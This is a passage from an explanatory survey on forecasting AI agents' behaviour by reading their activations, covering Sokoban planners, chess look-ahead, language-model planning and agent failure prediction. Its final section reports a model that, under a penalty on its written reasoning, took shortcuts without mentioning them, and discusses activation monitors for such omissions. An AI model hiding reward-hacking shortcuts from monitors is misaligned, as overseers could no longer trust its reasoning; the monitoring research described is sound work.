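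The network's connections show how it builds a route. One set of connections extends a path one square at a time and favors straight lines over turns. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it, so another path can replace it. When two short-term paths for a box conflict, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. In a puzzle with two equally good routes, both were active at first, and one had suppressed the other by the second step. Before that, the network had not settled on a route, so even a perfect reading of its activations would have shown two candidates.

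The network normally takes the shorter route because that route connects to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. Many forecasting methods assume that an agent always prefers the shortest path, which would have given the wrong prediction here.

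The agent sometimes pushes one box, switches to another and then returns to the first. The researchers could not explain when it switches, which a forecaster would need to know. They could also change its route by making small changes to the board that should not have mattered. They found the same main mechanisms in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the findings do not depend on a single training run.

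### Looking ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero provides evidence from a much stronger player and a different kind of network. Its policy network, a transformer, can suggest a move without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) reports that a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Activations on the squares of future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move. Some attention heads moved information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones.

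The 92% applies only to positions in which Leela finds a single best line, and the researchers selected puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead. In such positions, an observer with another strong chess program could probably make the same forecast. The result shows that the network represents future moves, but not that reading them from the network predicts its play better than another chess program would.

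Cruz (2025) studied a longer horizon in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The network also appears to represent several possible lines at once, and how it looks ahead depends strongly on the position. A forecaster who decoded one good line would therefore need to know whether it was the leading candidate. The opponent may also choose a reply that the line does not include.

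An agent may represent a correct line and still play a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) attributes Leela's failures on puzzles it "forgets" to learned priors about which moves are usually good, which override its look-ahead. If so, an observer who decodes the winning line could still predict the wrong move.

### Reading the agent or simulating it

An observer can run a copy of an agent in a simulator and watch what it does, instead of reading its activations. Chung and colleagues compared the two approaches in Sokoban over a horizon of five moves, using four types of agent. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with a learned model of the environment. MuZero follows a search procedure that programmers designed, while Thinker learns how to search. The DRC plans implicitly, and IMPALA, a standard reinforcement-learning agent, shows no sign of planning.

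For the explicit planners, the forecaster received the agent's imagined moves and their predicted results. MuZero's plans more than doubled the share of fully correct forecasts, and Thinker's helped by a similar amount. Giving the forecaster MuZero's three most-explored lines instead of one brought no benefit and made forecasts of events slightly worse.

For the DRC and IMPALA, the researchers trained a separate model of the environment and ran the agent in it for five steps. Forecasts based on these simulations were better than those based on the agents' activations or on the plans of MuZero and Thinker. The simulations were also very good for predicting whether the agent would step on an arbitrary blue square, which activations had not helped with. The environment model was almost exact, and neither the game nor the agents' choices involved chance, so the simulated agent did nearly the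 same as the real one.

Chung and colleagues then made accurate simulation difficult in three ways:

- They used a much smaller model, which in one example pushed a box through a wall and lost the blue square.
- They replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with no action at all. The model could predict only one outcome for each action, so its picture of the agent gradually faded.
- They showed the agent at a random location within one step of its true position. In the model's predictions, the agent vanished altogether.

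Action forecasts from the explicit planners' plans generally lost less accuracy than forecasts from simulation. A planner can choose a sensible sequence of moves even if its model gets many details wrong, and the forecaster sees those moves. A simulated agent may encounter impossible boards unlike any from its training and behave in ways the real agent would not. Neither method was consistently better at forecasting events, probably because a poor model often fails to represent the event. These results come from only one trained agent of each type in each condition.

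Simulation also requires the observer to have a copy of the agent and a model that produces the same kind of input as the real world. Such a model is feasible for a puzzle board but difficult to build for a self-driving car's cameras. Chung and colleagues did not simulate the explicit planners, partly because each simulated move would have required further planning inside the simulation.

The comparison may understate how much the DRC's activations can help a forecaster. The forecaster received raw activations and had to learn their format from at most 50,000 examples. The agent had also trained for only 25 million moves, a tenth as many as the agent in which Bush and colleagues found plans. In their agent, plans were still slightly harder to decode after 50 million moves than at the end of training. A fairer test would decode the arrows, use them to trace the agent's route and then compare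 that forecast with a simulation.

### A commitment and a tendency

The DRC builds a route for each new board and can rebuild it when a wall appears, whereas a temporal map learned from experience, such as a successor representation, would have no entries for a puzzle the agent had never seen. The decoded routes also do not fade with distance in the same way. With γ at 0.9, a successor representation would have an entry of only 0.04 for a visit that is certain to happen 30 steps ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues found that path activations do not appear to follow discounted reward. On boards much larger than those used in training, however, activations weakened as paths grew, and the original network could not extend some plans beyond 10 to 15 squares.

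Sokoban is nevertheless an imperfect test of whether an observer can read a commitment. Because the whole board is visible and nothing is random, an exact successor representation for one puzzle and this agent would contain only the future that will actually occur. Sokoban has no equivalent of the trips to C and D in the first maze. The puzzle with two equally good routes comes closest, because the board alone does not favor either route, but after two steps the activations show which one the agent will take.

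### Small worlds and chosen concepts

The clearest results come from networks whose memory has the same grid layout as the game, so the researchers knew where to look. Bush and colleagues found similar plans in a more ordinary network without recurrent memory, and the network refined these plans from layer to layer. They also report preliminary results from a simple version of Pac-Man. Whether a generic agent learns to plan in a generic environment is still unknown. In an agent without a gridlike memory, an observer would have to search all the activations in a layer, and a linear probe might not be enough.

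The observer also has to think of the right concept to probe for. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and the main research question, but not the published findings. The best system recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings, though it missed the bidirectional search. The other systems recovered between 6% and 19%, partly because they chose unsuitable concepts to probe for at the start. AI can therefore do much of the search for a plan's format, but it can miss the plan if it starts with a wrong guess.

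*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that forage in an arena of 96 by 96 squares but see only a window of 9 by 11. The agents have no built-in world model, yet after exploring they return directly to places where they found food. The researchers tested for foresight by training linear decoders to predict an agent's later position from its memory, but a decoder could succeed just by reading the agent's location and direction of travel. Past behavior also helped predict where an agent would go, since agents choosing among known food patches preferred those where they had eaten less often.

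## Reading plans inside language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its basic training trains it only to predict the next token. Its activations nevertheless contain information about text it has not yet written. How useful this information is for forecasting depends on how far ahead it reaches and whether it adds anything to what a careful reader could guess from the text so far.

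### Preparation and breadcrumbs

A model halfway through a recipe for onion soup represents the topic because the topic helps predict the next word. An observer who decoded the topic could also predict that "onion" will soon appear again, although the model has done nothing to prepare for that word. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls this explanation "breadcrumbs". The alternative is "pre-caching", in which the model computes something to help predict a later token, even though it doesn't help predict the next one.

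Researchers can test for pre-caching with myopic training, which stops errors on later tokens from influencing what the model learns to compute at earlier ones. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* found little pre-caching in GPT-2 but more in larger models.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) uses a simple task to show why a model might need to compute information before it is useful. The first half of each text is random, and the second half repeats whichever tokens most often followed the letter A in the first half. In the random half, recording that the previous token was A does not help the model predict the next token, but the model needs that information to predict the second half. Small transformers learned the task with ordinary training but failed with myopic training.

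Predicting natural text also requires some pre-caching. In tiny models that Rofin and colleagues trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the average loss from 2.53 to 3.29, which is roughly equivalent to halving the probability the model assigns to each correct token. The myopic models still represented grammar almost as well as those trained normally.

But pre-caching does not seem to be the main reason observers can read upcoming tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues measured whether removing each feature mostly changed the next prediction or later ones. They then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five positions ahead. The map relied less on the features that mostly changed later predictions, as the breadcrumbs explanation predicts. This result is an average over ordinary text in a small model, so it could miss occasional planning.

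### Decoding the next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode a whole paragraph before Llama-3.2-3B had written any of it, using the activations at the blank line before the paragraph. One method transplanted these activations into a copy of the model with an otherwise empty prompt and let the copy generate text. A second method used a linear map to turn the activations into a summary of the paragraph's meaning, which a separate decoder converted into text.

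Paragraphs that the model wrote without any information about the original averaged 0.20 on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.43 for the transplant and 0.55 for the linear map. Giving the model the first five tokens of the original produced 0.50, so the activations helped about as much as five tokens of text. The linear map's paragraphs were on a related subject or closer 76% of the time, but only 3% shared moderately detailed content with the original. The transplant matched the subject less often (43%) but shared such content more often (15%).

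Running the model again on the whole conversation predicted the paragraph better than either method. The rewritten paragraph had a similarity of 0.82, and its subject matched 99% of the time. Anyone with the text and a copy of the model could make this better forecast without decoding anything, much as simulation outperformed activations in Sokoban. The decoded subject could also be a breadcrumb, because the conversation so far often makes the next subject easy to guess.

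Longer-range forecasts were weaker. A linear map applied to the activations at the start of a response produced outlines that matched the subject at least moderately 54% of the time, but only 24% of the outlines shared even minimal detail. In Gemma 2 9B, the topic of the next paragraph was barely detectable in the last few tokens of the current one. The average similarity to the next topic was 0.12 before the blank line between them, 0.48 at the line and 0.65 after it.

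*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) decoded the types of upcoming events in stories, such as whether an event is social or happens inside a character's mind. Its predictions beat a baseline for the next four to nine events, depending on the model. But the baseline used only how common each event type was and ignored the story so far, and the predictions furthest ahead covered only 5 to 12 stories.

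### Why some tasks force a model to look ahead

To find a path through a network, a model has to choose the first step from several neighbors of the starting point. Some of them do not lead to the destination, and the model cannot tell which from the first step alone. It can choose reliably only if it has already worked out some of the later steps.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared this task with writing sentences in an artificial grammar. They trained small transformers on each task and measured how much the activations from reading the prompt revealed about the activations behind each later token. Because activations contain too many numbers to compare directly, a separate network assigned each set of them to one of a limited number of codes. The measure was mutual information:

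I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))].

Here X is the code for the prompt and Y is the code for a later token. The result is zero if knowing one code does not help predict the other.

In the grammar, mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. It did not decline steadily like this in path-finding. For paths with two intermediate steps, the prompt's activations contained more information about the second step than about the first. The second step must connect to the goal, so it may be easier to work out, and a model could start there and work backward.

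The path-finding models also kept information about paths they did not take. Each problem had two correct paths and one decoy, with no intermediate steps in common. When a model trained in the standard way solved a short problem, its activations contained 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy, and for longer paths the ratio was 1.45. An observer who decoded a valid path might therefore have found the one the model would not take. The study did not alter any activations, so it does not show that the models used this information.

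Most text has no such constraints. A writer can begin a sentence in many ways and still finish it sensibly, so a model has little need to settle on a particular word far in advance. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on ordinary text and found that by eight tokens ahead, the probes predicted the exact token no better than word frequencies did. This is compatible with the paragraph results because a topic is much easier to predict than a particular word.

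Models also seem to plan only a short way ahead in written reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that a probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two steps, even in a model trained on the tasks. Activations early in the reasoning generally did not contain a precise plan for the rest.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from rhyming couplets. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes their result. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" and "habit". The model normally ended the second line with "like a starving rabbit".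 When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit" instead.

The features represented a future word and influenced the words leading up to it, so they count as a plan. But an observer could not have used them to predict that word with certainty, because two candidates were active at once.

Nainani and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general test with two requirements. A feature must promote a specific later token, and suppressing the feature early must change the next token, change at least one token in between and remove the later token from the output. If suppression works only immediately before the later token, the model is improvising. The test leaves out cases where the later token already appears in the prompt, since the model might just be copying it.

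Gemma 2 2B completed nearly the same couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature passed the test. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. Features did pass the test on some programming problems. In one, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, and it wrote a comma where it could have closed the bracket. At that point a feature already promoted the "1" that the model would need eight tokens later to select the second element. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket and its program failed.

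Another of their examples, a formula for tetrahedral numbers, is less convincing. The earliest feature that passed the test was on the word "find" near the start of the prompt. The model probably hadn't yet read which number to find, so the feature could hardly have been a plan for the formula. Evidently a feature can pass the test without being a plan, because suppressing it disrupts the answer in some other way.

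In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that larger models planned more. Models that planned represented an upcoming word such as "accountant" and therefore wrote "an" instead of "a" before it. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

Ma and Rui show how misleading a probe can be on its own. They trained probes to predict the final word of a couplet from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens earlier on average. These probes did far better than those for ordinary text at the same distance, and their advantage over probes at the next position grew with model size. The next step was to replace the activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme and count how often the model switched to the new rhyme. The results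 when they replaced every layer at one position were:

| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the rhyme information at the line break. The other models took it from the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme, although a probe could also read the rhyme at the line break in the largest of these models. In Gemma 3 27B, five attention heads carried most of the information from the last word to the line break.

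Even the positive result differs slightly from Anthropic's. The replacement changed which sound the second line had to end with, but the model might not yet have chosen a word. The experiment also used only five pairs of couplets. An observer who could read the first line would already know the required sound, so the activations would improve their forecast only if they also revealed the word.

### Forecasting what an agent will do

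Forecasting a language-model agent means predicting its actions, such as moves, edits or commands, each of which may follow a long passage of text. No published study appears to have used activations to forecast such an agent's individual actions over dozens of steps. The closest test used GPT-OSS-20B in grid mazes, where the best probe correctly predicted the next action 66% of the time.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a probe used activations from before the model's written reasoning to predict its actions. It got the first action right 41.5% of the time, the first five all right 7.3% of the time and the first seven all right 3.8% of the time. Random guesses would get five in a row right only 0.1% of the time, so the activations contained information about the route.

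However, an observer who could see the maze might not have needed the probe. In the densest mazes, which have only one direct route to the goal, the agent made the best move 66.6% of the time. An observer who always predicted that move in those mazes would have been right about as often as the best probe was across all the mazes.

The activations may be more useful for predicting mistakes. The researchers decoded the agent's internal map of the maze, which was only about 75% accurate, and computed the best moves on that map. On average, 58% of the agent's wrong moves in the real maze were correct on the decoded map. Some of these matches would occur by chance, because an inaccurate map can make almost any move look sensible. Replacing activations in a single layer at the positions the probes had read did not change the agent's actions, so the experiment did not show that the decoded information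 was a plan.

Researchers have also studied longer runs by coding agents. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that these agents represent the state of a program across past and future edits. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) used recordings from that study to test whether activations can be used to forecast an event, the failure of a run.

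Their measure is the probability that a predictor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance. Earlier studies had reported scores of 0.85 to 0.94, but they mixed runs from many tasks. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of two tasks and solves the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that always assigns the second task a higher risk scores 0.90 without using any information from the runs, but it cannot predict which attempts at either task will fail.

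Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same task. Two models had tried each of 500 programming tasks ten times, and they applied linear probes to the models' activations after one, three, five and ten turns. The probes' average scores were 0.513 for the first model and 0.509 for the second. For the first model, the data ruled out a score of about 0.55 or higher. The probes could extract other information from the same activations, since they identified the software project almost perfectly.

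The activations revealed what kind of task the agent faced but very little about how this attempt would turn out. One possible reason is that the outcome was still unsettled early in a run, since language models usually choose tokens partly at random and a later choice may decide whether the run succeeds. In another set of runs, the score for predictions from the agents' visible behavior rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Failures of stronger agents were also harder to predict. In simulations based on one of the two models, stopping runs predicted to fail saved enough computation to be worthwhile only when the score reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

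### Reading the written reasoning instead

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so an observer can read it. Reading it may predict the next action better than a probe does. GPT-OSS-20B had usually chosen a move by the end of its reasoning, so a reader could probably have identified the move more often than the best probe, which did so 66% of the time.

A written plan can also cover many steps, but the agent may not follow it. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) asked an agent based on Llama 3.1 70B to write a plan for a household task. They replayed the same actions with and without the plan in the agent's history and compared the activations. The cosine distance between them was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. The drop does not show that the agent had abandoned the plan, because its later notes could repeat parts of the plan in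 both versions. In Qwen3 32B, the distance grew over time.

The more serious problem, which Levy and colleagues raised, is that written reasoning often omits what shaped the behavior. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) presents evidence that models can encode a decision to use a tool before they write the reasoning that appears to justify it. Training can make such omissions more common. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, so an observer who relied on the text would have thought the problem was shrinking. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

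Researchers can check a model's activations for what its text leaves out. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) trains classifiers to predict a model's final output from its activations throughout the reasoning. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* predicts how likely a behavior is after each sentence, which is useful when the reasoning could still continue in several ways. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) predicts the activations of an entire answer before its first token, including how they would vary if the model answered again.

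An activation classifier detects only the behaviors researchers trained it to recognize, while a reader of the text may notice an unexpected plan. Google's result doesn't show that activations would have revealed the unmentioned shortcuts. To find out, researchers could give one forecaster the written reasoning and another both the reasoning and the activations, then compare their forecasts on runs where the text omits the shortcut.
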